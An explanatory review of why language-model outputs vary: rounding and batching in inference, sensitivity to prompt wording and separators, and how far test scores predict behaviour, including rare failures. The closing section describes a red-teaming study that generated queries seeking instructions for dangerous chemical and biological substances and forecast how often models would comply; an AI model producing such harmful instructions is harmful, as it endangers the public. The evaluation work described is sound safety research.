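Computers store most numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Language models often run in BF16, a 16-bit format so coarse that the next number it can store after 1 is about 1.0078. The computer rounds the result of each addition to a number the format can store.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* that the total of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16 depends on the order in which they are added. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

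At this scale, FP16, another 16-bit format, has steps one-eighth the size of BF16's, and the 32-bit format FP32 has steps 1/65,536 the size of BF16's. In FP32, both orders give the same total in this example, but other FP32 sums still depend on the order.

A language model adds up long lists of products at every layer, and a graphics processor (GPU) divides this work among many units. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how the number of requests processed at once can change the order of addition. With one request, the GPU may split a sum between two units and calculate (a + b) + (c + d). Four requests keep every unit busy, so each sum stays on one unit, which calculates ((a + b) + c) + d.

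Servers group requests into batches, so the order of addition in one user's calculation can depend on how many other people are using the server. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) identifies this as the main reason greedy decoding can give different outputs for the same prompt on commercial services. When the company repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit. This is evidence against the common explanation that the differences arise because parallel units finish in an unpredictable order. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) also found that whole models gave identical results when the inputs, hardware, software, number format and division of work among GPUs stayed the same.

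Different GPUs can produce different results even on the same batch. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that the software chooses different multiplication routines for different GPU types. The multiplication circuits also round differently from one GPU generation to the next.

### From the last digit to the next token

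Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often batching changes the most likely next token. They ran ordinary text through a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, first alone and then in a batch of 32. Among 32,640 positions, the token changed at 320 in BF16 (about 1%), 45 in FP16 and none in FP32. Running the text alone twice never changed a token. In another FP16 test, all 62 changes occurred among the 4.3% of positions where the logit margin was below 0.05.

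Such a test can miss the problem by chance. For texts of 384 tokens in BF16, batches of 8 and 16 changed the margin at more than half the positions, but a batch of 32 changed none. At 512 tokens, no batch size had any effect, so someone who tested only at that length would wrongly conclude that the system always gives identical results.

Yuan and colleagues show how probabilities changed between two runs of a reasoning model. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65% to 46.64% for "know". The first pair corresponds to a logit margin of 0.125, which is a single step in BF16 for numbers between 16 and 32.

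### Three regimes of tiny differences

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, examined how rounding affects very small input changes in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, two open models. They worked mainly in FP32, added a change of size ε to the prompt's vectors and calculated the growth factor

D(ε, v) = ‖f(x + εv) − f(x)‖ / ε

Here x stands for the prompt's vectors, v is the direction of the change, and f(x) is the final token's vector just before the model converts it into logits. In exact arithmetic, D would approach a fixed value for each direction as ε shrinks, and the Jacobian would give that value. With rounding, there are three regimes:

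- **Constant:** the change is so small that rounding erases it, and the output stays identical to the last bit.
- **Chaotic:** the change is large enough to alter some rounded numbers, and the resulting rounding errors determine how far the output moves.
- **Signal-dominated:** the change outweighs the rounding errors, and the output responds roughly as the Jacobian predicts.

For the prompt "The capital of France is", the constant regime held for changes up to about 10⁻¹⁰. This limit varied only about threefold across 4,096 directions, even though the Jacobian stretches changes in some directions 615-fold and shrinks others almost to zero. Lower precision moves the boundaries between regimes to larger changes but does not remove the regimes.

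At ε = 0.1, changes along the more sensitive directions grew more as they passed through the layers. At ε = 10⁻¹⁰, changes in all the directions shown grew by similar factors, and by the later layers they were very large relative to their starting size. Islam and colleagues call this an avalanche, in which a tiny change either vanishes in the early layers or sets off rounding differences that spread through the rest of the network.

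They report growth factors above a million, but these do not establish chaos in the strict sense. If an input change is large enough to survive rounding, the size of the resulting output difference depends mostly on rounding errors, not on the size of the change, ε. Suppose the output difference is always 10⁻⁴. The growth factor is then a million for a change of 10⁻¹⁰ and ten million for a change of 10⁻¹¹, although the output moves no further. When the researchers averaged 100 calculations with slight random noise, their estimate of the growth factor in the most sensitive direction fell from above 900 to about 600, close to the value of 615 given by the Jacobian.

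To see whether such small differences can change a token, Islam and colleagues adjusted the vectors of the France prompt until the top two tokens were almost tied. They then varied the vectors along two directions at a time, in steps of 10⁻¹⁰, and recorded which token ranked first at each point of a grid. Between 15% and 16% of pairs of neighbouring points gave different tokens, and each grid contained about 800 separate regions. If a single straight line separated the two tokens, at most about 0.5% of pairs would differ.

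However, the researchers constructed this near-tie. On ordinary prompts from two data sets, the average margin was between 0.54 and 0.98, and tiny changes moved the final vector by at most 0.015. In three of the four combinations of model and data set, the margin stayed the same to four decimal places. In the fourth, it fell only from an average of 0.54 to a minimum of 0.50. Rounding errors therefore usually don't change the next token after an ordinary prompt. They are more likely to change a long answer, because a near-tie could occur at any of its thousands of tokens.

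Islam and colleagues also suggest that rounding explains many failures of systems in which several models work together, but they did not test any such system.

### Effects on test scores

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on complete answers. They tested two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and two models that answer more briefly, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each model answered mathematics and programming questions with greedy decoding under 12 combinations of two GPU types, two GPU counts (two and four) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). The table shows the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 30 problems from the AIME competition and on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

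| Measure across the 12 settings | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of accuracy, AIME | 9.2 points | 5.7 points | 0 |
| Standard deviation of accuracy, MATH500 | 1.0 point | 1.1 points | 0.1 points |
| Typical standard deviation of answer length, AIME | 9,190 tokens | 5,990 tokens | 0 |
| Typical standard deviation of answer length, MATH500 | 2,774 tokens | 2,090 tokens | 139 tokens |
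| Questions with diverging answers, MATH500 | 99.6% | 86.0% | 5.8% |
| Average first-divergence time, MATH500 | 65 tokens | 395 tokens | 1,826 tokens |

The spread on AIME is large partly because each question is worth 3.3 points. If every answer had an independent 50% chance of being right, the standard deviation would be 9.1 points, about the same as the spread measured in BF16. On MATH500, nearly every answer diverged in BF16, yet the score varied by only about one point because most changes between right and wrong cancelled out.

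The two models with shorter answers varied less. In BF16, their accuracy had a standard deviation of less than two points on AIME and less than one on MATH500. Between 78% and 90% of their MATH500 answers still diverged.

Rounding matters less to the average score when answers are sampled randomly. Yuan and colleagues also ran the Qwen-based reasoning model at a temperature of 0.7 and averaged several answers per AIME question. Across six settings in BF16, the standard deviation of the score was 1.7 points with 16 answers per question and 0.4 points with 64. In FP32 it was 1.2 and 0.7 points, so with 64 answers most of the remaining variation probably came from the sampling.

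### Changing only the number format

Changing the number format can alter most of a model's answers, even on a single GPU. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared BF16 with FP16 in six models with 1.1 to 7 billion weights. Repeated runs in the same format were identical, but 49–100% of answers differed between formats, depending on the model and the test.

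The average score can stay nearly the same while many individual results change. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved 27 of 100 school-level maths problems in BF16 and 28 in FP16. It solved nine of the problems only in BF16 and ten only in FP16, so 19 results changed. For Llama-3.2-3B, a more accurate model on these problems, only 2% of the results changed. The text of an answer can also change without affecting the result. On HumanEval, a programming test, only 26% of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's answers were identical in both formats, but the two programs both passed or both failed on 98% of the problems.

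Du and colleagues then compared the prompts whose answers diverged with those whose answers stayed the same. In TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, the rounding difference after the last layer was about as large for prompts that diverged (1.02) as for prompts that didn't (1.14). But the average logit margin at the step they compared was only 0.04 for prompts that diverged, against 5.7 for the rest. A rounding difference of ordinary size was therefore enough to change a token when the top two candidates were nearly tied.

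Yuan and colleagues' results bear on whether greedy runs diverge because rounding errors grow exponentially or because the runs eventually reach a near-tie between tokens that a small error can flip. Switching from BF16 to FP16 made the rounding steps eight times finer and the average first-divergence time about six times longer. The near-tie explanation predicts a roughly proportional increase. With exponential growth at 0.05 per token, the switch would have delayed divergence by only about 42 tokens, but it delayed it by 330. In FP32, none of the Qwen-based model's AIME answers diverged, even though they can run to thousands of tokens. The comparison is rough because every step adds new rounding errors and many answers end before a late divergence could occur, but it favours the near-tie explanation.

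### Remedies and their cost

The simplest remedy is to calculate in FP32, which takes about twice as much memory and time as BF16. Yuan and colleagues' alternative, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each multiplication. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged in their test.

Higher precision makes divergence rare but doesn't rule it out. Cooper and colleagues ran seven test multiplications through LayerCast on three GPU types, and none gave identical bits on all three. Their method, ReproFuse, also calculates in FP32 but makes the order of addition depend only on the size of the multiplication. With ReproFuse, all seven results were identical on the three GPU types, and complete models ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as with LayerCast. ReproFuse guarantees identical results for multiplications by weight matrices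 but not for attention.

Batch-invariant computation keeps the faster 16-bit formats and adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab tested it on Qwen3-235B, a large open model, by asking for 1,000 greedy answers to the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". With standard software, the model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With batch-invariant software, all 1,000 answers were identical.

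The fixed order slows the GPU because it can no longer use the fastest arrangement for each batch. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with standard software and 42 seconds with an improved batch-invariant version. Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant software cut the number of requests a server could handle by up to 74%. Their alternative, CoRun, processes each prompt separately, then fills every batch to the same size during generation so that the faster standard routines always add in the same order. It handled 15–324% more work than batch-invariant software. Neither approach guarantees the same answer on a different type of GPU.

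The method has spread, and its overhead is falling. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a repeatable mode for SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) calls the overhead of batch-invariant generation in DeepSeek's own software negligible, and *Detent* (2026) reports speeds close to those of standard software.

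Other methods reduce divergence without eliminating it. Du and colleagues recalculated only the final logits in FP32, and only when the margin was below 0.001. This raised the share of TinyLlama's maths answers that were identical in BF16 and FP16 from 41% to 63% and added less than 4% to the running time. However, the benefit disappeared at a batch size of eight. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty instead trained a model to have larger margins. This reduced the share of answers that changed with the batch from 54% to 38%, but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

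### What exact repeatability leaves unchanged

Fixing the order of addition makes the rounding errors the same every time, but it doesn't remove them or widen the margins. In the Feynman example, the model still comes close to a tie at the 103rd token. The software now always resolves it the same way, but a slightly different prompt could still change which token is chosen. Similarly, a reasoning model tested on AIME with one fixed setting would get the same score every time, but that score could be anywhere in the range that the 12 settings produced, so it may not be representative.

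Exact repeatability therefore means that the same input gets the same answer, but the model remains just as sensitive to small changes in the input. Cooper and colleagues found this by accident, because the standard chat format of Llama-3.2 inserts the current date into the prompt and some of their tests ran past midnight. The model then gave different answers to up to 37.6% of prompts in comparisons that would otherwise have shown no differences. The new date affected ReproFuse as well as the standard software, because it changed the model's input.

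## How rewording a prompt changes answers and scores

Prompt sensitivity is the variation in a language model's answers or scores across prompts that ask for the same thing. Published measurements range from less than one percentage point to more than 45, largely because researchers change different parts of the prompt, mark the answers differently and test different models. A new wording also often changes which questions a model gets right without changing how many, so a stable score can hide a lot of variation.

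### Why a changed word is not a tiny change

Replacing "motives" with "motivations" swaps one token's vector for another some distance away, with no token in between. A typo can be more disruptive because a misspelt word may split into several tokens, which shifts the position of everything after it. A Lyapunov exponent describes only how vanishingly small differences grow or shrink, so it need not predict the effect of either change.

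Suppose a model is choosing between two answers, and the first leads by a logit gap of 6, which gives it a probability of 99.8%. At that point, the probability changes by only about 0.25 percentage points per unit of gap. If a rewording lowers the gap by 8, this slope predicts a fall of 2 points, but the probability actually falls to 12%. The same calculation can also overestimate the change. Starting from a tie, it predicts an impossible rise of 200 points when the gap grows by 8.

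### The first-order account

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, use such a slope calculation to explain why prompts with the same meaning get different responses. They take the vector at the last token of each prompt, h₀ and h₁, at a given layer. A first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curve with a straight line near one point, then gives

log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

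Here π(y | h) is the probability of the next token y, usually the correct answer, and g is the gradient of its logarithm at h₀. The right-hand side is at most the length of g times the distance between the two vectors. If the gradient has length 0.1 and the vectors are 10 apart, this limit is 1, so the probability can change by at most a factor of 2.7. It changes that much only if the difference between the vectors points exactly along the gradient. If a tenth of the difference lies in that direction, the probability changes by about 10%.

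Liu and Chu combined 12 prompt templates with 500 questions from each of several data sets and tested models with up to 4 billion weights. In Llama-3.2-3B, the gradient shrank from layer to layer, but the distance between the vectors for prompts with the same meaning grew from almost zero to about 70, so the upper limit rose. In an image classifier, by contrast, images of the same class moved closer together through most of the layers. They conclude that language models are sensitive to wording because they move prompts with the same meaning further apart.

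The straight-line approximation holds only when the two vectors are close together, and a distance of 70 may be too far, so the calculated limit is not a guarantee. The comparison with the image classifier is also uneven, because Liu and Chu scaled the image vectors to length 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 is possible only without that scaling. Vectors in the residual stream also get longer with depth, which may account for some of the growth in distance.

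Some evidence suggests that the distance matters. Within each model family, models with a higher calculated limit tended to score higher on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity, though each family included only two or three models. Forcing the two vectors to be equal at one layer also made the outputs more alike. This suggests that rewording affects the output through the difference between the vectors, but it does not test the straight-line approximation. The account also covers only the next token, not a whole answer.

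The distances do help to compare types of edit. In tests on open-ended instructions with Qwen1.5-4B, typos moved the vector furthest, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by replacing one to three words with synonyms. Liu and Chu suggest that typos do so because they most disrupt how the text is split into tokens.

### How much scores fall

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measured how such edits affect test scores. The researchers altered the questions in eight published tests, six of them multiple-choice. They used an AI judge to check samples of the altered questions, and human experts also checked samples of the riskiest edits. In 99.8% of the checked cases, the altered question still contained everything needed to answer it.

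The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy five of the eight models lost under the most harmful edit of each type, compared with the original prompt. Each figure is an average over the six multiple-choice tests.

| Type of edit | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words: typos, extra spaces, split or merged words | 6.5 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
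| Padding: spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 6.7 | 21.6 |
| Added context, such as a persona or an emotional phrase | 1.6 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrases written by a language model | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

The widely quoted maximum drop of about 21% is for Llama-3.1-8B with padding and is not typical. Typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, by about 2%. The model's figure of 6.5 is higher because it is based on the most harmful word-level edit for each test. The effects of edits can also add up, and applying two in a row lowered Qwen3-8B's MMLU score by up to 45 points.

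Step-by-step reasoning helped only a little. Under three of the most harmful word-level edits, Claude Opus 4.5 lost an average of 2.8 points when it answered directly and 2.4 when it reasoned first. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its results may understate what it can do. Newer models have since overtaken both, so these figures do not show how sensitive the strongest models of late 2026 are.

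A single edit changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, though this counts any swap, even between two models with almost equal scores. Quotation marks and line breaks changed the order most, while splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation left it mostly unchanged.

### Separating hard questions from sensitive ones

Romanou and colleagues also split the variation in a model's results into two parts. They record a 1 for each correct answer and a 0 for each wrong one, for every question under every wording. If pᵢ is the share of wordings under which the model answers question i correctly, the total variance is

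variance = [variance of pᵢ across questions] + [average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]

The first term measures how much questions differ in difficulty for that model. The second measures how often the result for the same question changes with the wording. The brittleness score is the second term's share of the total.

Suppose a test has ten questions. A model always gets six right and two wrong, and gets the other two right under half the wordings. Its average accuracy is 70% and the total variance is 0.21, of which 0.16 comes from differences in difficulty between questions and 0.05 from wording. The brittleness score is wording's share of the total, 0.05/0.21, or 24%. The model could still score 70% under every wording if each one made it get one of the two sensitive questions right and the other wrong. The brittleness score therefore measures how much results on individual questions vary, not how much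 the average does.

Wording accounted for roughly half the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. These shares are upper limits, because Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so they could not separate the effect of wording from any randomness between runs.

A high share of variance from wording can also reflect guessing. If a model guesses at random on four-option questions, it has a 25% chance of being right on every question, so all the variance appears to come from wording. Wording accounted for more than half the variance on MMLU and on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models already know the tested material about equally well, so the remaining differences come mostly from robustness. Guessing may be another reason on GPQA, because its questions are very hard.

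### Separators and synonyms

Some of the largest effects come from changes that carry no meaning. In many tests, a model sees a few solved examples before the question. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character that separates these examples, trying 30 options such as a line break, a comma and a hash sign. The gap between the best and worst separator on MMLU was 16 points for Llama-3.1-70B, 18 for Llama-3.1-8B, 23 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29 for Gemma-2-9B. The researchers could make any model in their ranking come first by choosing the right separator.

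GPT-4o had the largest gap, 46 points, scoring 79% with "@" and 33% with "?". Its average across all the separators was 69%, so most of them must have worked reasonably well. The gap also depends on the test. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, it was only 2 to 10 points for the four open models.

A bad separator seems to make it harder for a model to use the examples in its prompt. When looking up an entry in a list, Llama-3.1-8B put 25% more attention on the right entry if the examples were separated by a line break rather than a space. Telling Qwen2.5-7B which separator the prompt used raised its average MMLU score from 50% to 64%, so many of its earlier mistakes came from the prompt's layout rather than missing knowledge.

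In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) instead rewrote the questions. They used a language model to replace words with synonyms in one version and to change the grammar in another, for example by turning active sentences into passive ones. Across 23 models, the synonyms lowered MMLU accuracy by an average of 7.7 points, and the grammar changes lowered it by 1.6. Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on familiar words than on an abstract grasp of language.

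Some of the loss may simply be because the synonyms did not always preserve the meaning. In one published example, the correct option in a question about Abraham Maslow's theory of motivation was reworded from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". The original is the name of the theory, so a person who knew the theory well could also hesitate over the new version.

The MMLU ranking hardly changed. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.98 with synonyms and 0.99 with changed grammar. With 23 models, 0.98 means that only two or three of the 253 pairs changed order. MMLU scores ranged from 13% to 86%, so most models were too far apart to swap places. On SQuAD, a reading test, and AMEGA, a test of medical advice, τ was between 0.87 and 0.93.

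Larger models lost more points on MMLU but fewer on the other two tests. The MMLU result may partly reflect the models' starting scores, since a small model that already scores close to chance has few points to lose.

### The scoring objection

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the way researchers mark answers. If the expected answer is "physician" and the model writes "doctor", a program that compares words marks it wrong. A different prompt may lead the same model to write "physician", which raises its score even though both answers are correct. Another common method compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed options instead of having it write an answer, and those probabilities can depend on the format the prompt asks for.

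Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six sets of questions, using 12 templates that varied the instructions and answer format but not the content of the questions. They marked the answers with conventional rules and then with a second language model, which judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

The difference was largest for Gemma-2-9B on ARC-Challenge. Under the conventional method, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the AI judge, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. Human markers closely agreed with the judge, and using another model as the judge gave similar results.

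For mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues also used a program that recognises different ways of writing the same expression, and the rankings were about as stable as with the AI judge. Better marking did not make every ranking reliable, however. On GPQA, the judge raised the correlation for the four open models only from 0.15 to 0.50.

Kostić and colleagues found a similar pattern on SQuAD. When they replaced words in the questions and passages with synonyms, Llama-3.3-70B's score fell by 5.1 points when answers had to match exactly, 3.5 when they earned credit for overlapping words, and 1.9 on a measure of similar meaning. The loss was smaller under more lenient scoring, though the three scales are not strictly comparable.

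### Why the measurements differ so much

NVIDIA (2025), in *Nemotron 3 Nano*, also reports small effects for newer models. It tested three reasoning models with prompts that differed in wording, level of detail, answer format and the position of the problem. It averaged eight runs for each prompt and calculated the standard deviation across prompts. On four tests, the standard deviation ranged from 0.4 to 0.8 points for NVIDIA's own model, 0.3 to 1.1 for Qwen3-30B and 1.0 to 1.9 for GPT-OSS-20B.

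Differences between the edits help reconcile these results with the large drops. Hua and colleagues, like NVIDIA, changed the instructions around a question, whereas the typos and synonyms changed the question itself. The studies mostly agree where the edits are similar. In the Brittlebench tests, paraphrases lowered the scores of seven of the eight models by at most 1.2 points, and GPT-5's by 5.7. The scoring objection is therefore strongest for differences in instructions and answer format, and Hua and colleagues' experiment does not show that models can handle typos.

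How large the effect looks also depends on the statistic used. GPT-4o's gap of 46 points between separators corresponds to a standard deviation of only 8.8. If scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 12 prompts are typically about 3.3 standard deviations apart. GPT-OSS-20B's standard deviation of 1.9 on GPQA would then mean a gap of about 6 points, and Nemotron's 0.4 a gap of about 1.4. Averaging eight runs also removes much of the random variation in a single run, while picking the worst of several single runs exaggerates it.

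Models still differ in how sensitive they are to rewording. When NVIDIA tested the three models with the same procedure, GPT-OSS-20B's scores on GPQA varied more than four times as much as Nemotron's. None of these studies searched systematically for the rewording that lowers scores most, so even the largest drops they found are not worst cases.

### Stable averages and unstable answers

Hua and colleagues' own data show that a model's individual answers can change while its average score stays steady. Human markers checked 50 questions from each of the six sets, each answered by one model under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2-9B's average score had a standard deviation of half a point, yet 14% of its results changed under at least one template. On GPQA, 48% of its results changed.

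Switching number formats had a similar effect on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which solved almost the same number of maths problems in both formats but not the same ones. Such changes may cancel out when someone compares models, but that doesn't help a user who asks only one question.

Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, measured how much of this instability a comparison of average scores would miss. The calculation uses two gaps. The local gap is the difference between the best and worst wording for each question, averaged over all questions. The global gap is the difference between the average scores of the best and worst wordings overall. The interaction fraction is

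interaction fraction = 1 − global gap / local gap

If the local gap is 20 points and the global gap is 9, the fraction is 55%. It would be zero if one wording were best for every question and another were worst for every question. Across 11 test sets and four models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, the fraction averaged 54%. The larger model in each family had a lower fraction, falling from 57% to 53% for Llama and from 66% to 41% for Qwen.

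More than half of the local gap therefore comes from particular combinations of wording and question. Choosing the prompt with the best average score can't remove this part, because another prompt would still work better for some questions.

### Training models to ignore the wording

A possible remedy is to train a model on many wordings of each task. Sadrieh did this with 48 data sets and tested the models on types of task not seen in training. Mixing the wordings raised average accuracy the most, but did not reliably make the results for individual questions more consistent.

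One reason may be that different wordings pull the weights in different directions during training. Sadrieh calculated a separate gradient for each wording and found that, for 57% of the weights in Llama-3.2-1B, at least two wordings pushed in opposite directions. Averaging the gradients, as ordinary training does, cancelled about a fifth of their size.

Sadrieh's method, Prompt-TIES, first discards the smallest 20% of the values in each wording's gradient, ignoring sign. Then, for each weight, it checks whether the positive or negative values have the larger total size and averages only the values with that sign. If three wordings would change a weight by +3, +2 and −1, ordinary averaging gives +1.3, while Prompt-TIES gives +2.5. A variant called Prompt-DARE discards values at random instead of by size.

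When all of a model's weights were trained, the two methods nearly halved the variance between wordings of the same question, with little loss of accuracy. Two older approaches add a training penalty for differences between wordings, one in the output probabilities and the other in the internal vectors. Neither reliably reduced the variance, and Sadrieh found that their benefits did not carry over from the training tasks to new ones. Su and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuning a small Llama model on varied separators did not make it less sensitive to them, possibly because the training data contained no prompts with solved examples.

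The scoring objection applies to Sadrieh's results too. The main measure was the overlap between the model's words and a reference answer, so a model could score higher by learning to give its answers in a consistent form. Sadrieh chose this measure because comparing the probabilities of fixed options can hide changes in what a model writes. A consistent form is useful when a program has to read the answer, but it doesn't show that the model consistently knows the answer.

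The near-halving also applies only to the two smallest models, which have 0.6 billion and 1 billion weights. Sadrieh trained only a small set of added weights in the 8-billion-weight models to save computing power, so the experiments don't show whether full training would work as well at that size.

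## How far test results predict behaviour on other inputs and runs

A test score is an average over a sample of questions, prompts and runs, and simple formulas give its likely error. Those formulas don't account for failures too rare to occur during the test, or for a model that behaves differently outside it.

### What a score estimates

Suppose a model answers 500 questions, drawn at random from a larger pool, and gets 80% right. The score estimates the share it would get right across the whole pool. Its standard error, the typical error that comes from drawing these 500 questions and not others, is

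√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018

or 1.8 percentage points. This figure does not depend on how predictable the answers are. One model might know 80% of the pool and always miss the rest. Another might get each question right in a random 80% of its runs. Nobody could predict the second model's next answer, but both scores have a standard error of 1.8 points. The models differ only when the tester repeats the 500 questions. The first gets the same score every time, so repetition adds nothing, while averaging ten runs of the second cuts its standard error to about 0.6 points. Most real models fall somewhere in between.

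Prompts add a second source of error, with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 1.9 points in the tests in *Nemotron 3 Nano*. A prompt that lowers a model's score does so on the whole test, so asking more questions with the same prompt doesn't average the effect away. With n questions and m prompts, the standard error is about

√( s(1 − s)/n + τ²/m )

where s is the score and τ is the standard deviation across prompts. The table uses a score of 80% and a τ of 1.5 points.

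| Test | Error from questions | Error from prompts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 questions, 1 prompt | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 5,000 questions, 1 prompt | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 500 questions, 10 prompts | 1.8 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 5,000 questions, 10 prompts | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

A tester can try ten prompts in the same number of runs as one by dividing the 500 questions among them. Testing several prompts makes sense if users will write their own. A company that will always use the same prompt should test that one.

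Other choices also affect many answers at once. Hardware and number formats can change a score, and so can the training run if the claim is about a training method rather than one finished model. Only testing several settings or training runs reduces these parts of the error. Related questions also make a score less precise. If the 500 questions consist of ten about each of 50 texts, and the model tends to get all ten right or all ten wrong, the standard error approaches the 5.7 points of a 50-question test.

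### Failures too rare for a test

If each use of a model fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. That may be good enough for a tool used 100 times, but over a million uses it allows up to 3,000 failures. To show with the same confidence that a billion uses would produce fewer than one failure on average, a tester would need three billion trials without a failure.

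Safety tests are much smaller than that. They typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A one-in-a-million failure has a 0.1% chance of appearing in 1,000 trials, but would happen about 1,000 times in a billion uses. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes plain sampling as computationally infeasible for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹.

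The 3/n limit also assumes that the trials are a random sample of later use. Testers often search for prompts that make a model fail, which finds failures faster but breaks this assumption. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that such a search shows where and how a model fails, but not how probable the failure is under ordinary prompts. The paper's method estimates how often a model uses extreme amounts of computing resources. Across 12 models, the estimates varied substantially with the model and the kind of prompt, so a rare-failure rate measured on one kind of prompt may not hold for another.

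### Forecasting rare behaviour

A single answer shows whether an unwanted behaviour occurred, but not how likely it was. Jones and colleagues therefore measure each query's elicitation probability, the probability that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the behaviour. A query that produced 100 refusals in a row may still have an elicitation probability of one in a thousand. Much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities.

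To estimate how high those probabilities will get in a larger set of queries, they convert each probability p into a score that rises with it:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

According to extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample, the upper ends of many different distributions take one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the shape called Gumbel, for which

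ln(share of queries that score above ψ) = aψ + b

at high scores. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to shares too small for the test to contain. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability by the same factor.

Suppose the highest probability is typically 10⁻⁶ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in queries, the highest probability will be about 0.2% among 10,000 queries and 1.7% among 100,000.

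In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, all designed to extract instructions for making the substance. The researchers calculated the probability that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku or one of their base versions would reply to each query with a specific harmful sentence. They then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest of these probabilities among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000.

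The remaining forecasts could be far off. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The average absolute error was below two percentage points, so most of those misses probably involved very small probabilities. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

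In a smaller experiment that was closer to real use, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that signals useful instructions. Their forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. They also predicted with 75% accuracy whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

Risk can also build up across many queries that are each unlikely to produce a harmful answer. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing one, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Forecasts of this combined risk from 1,000 test queries had an average error of 1.3 powers of ten, or a factor of 20.

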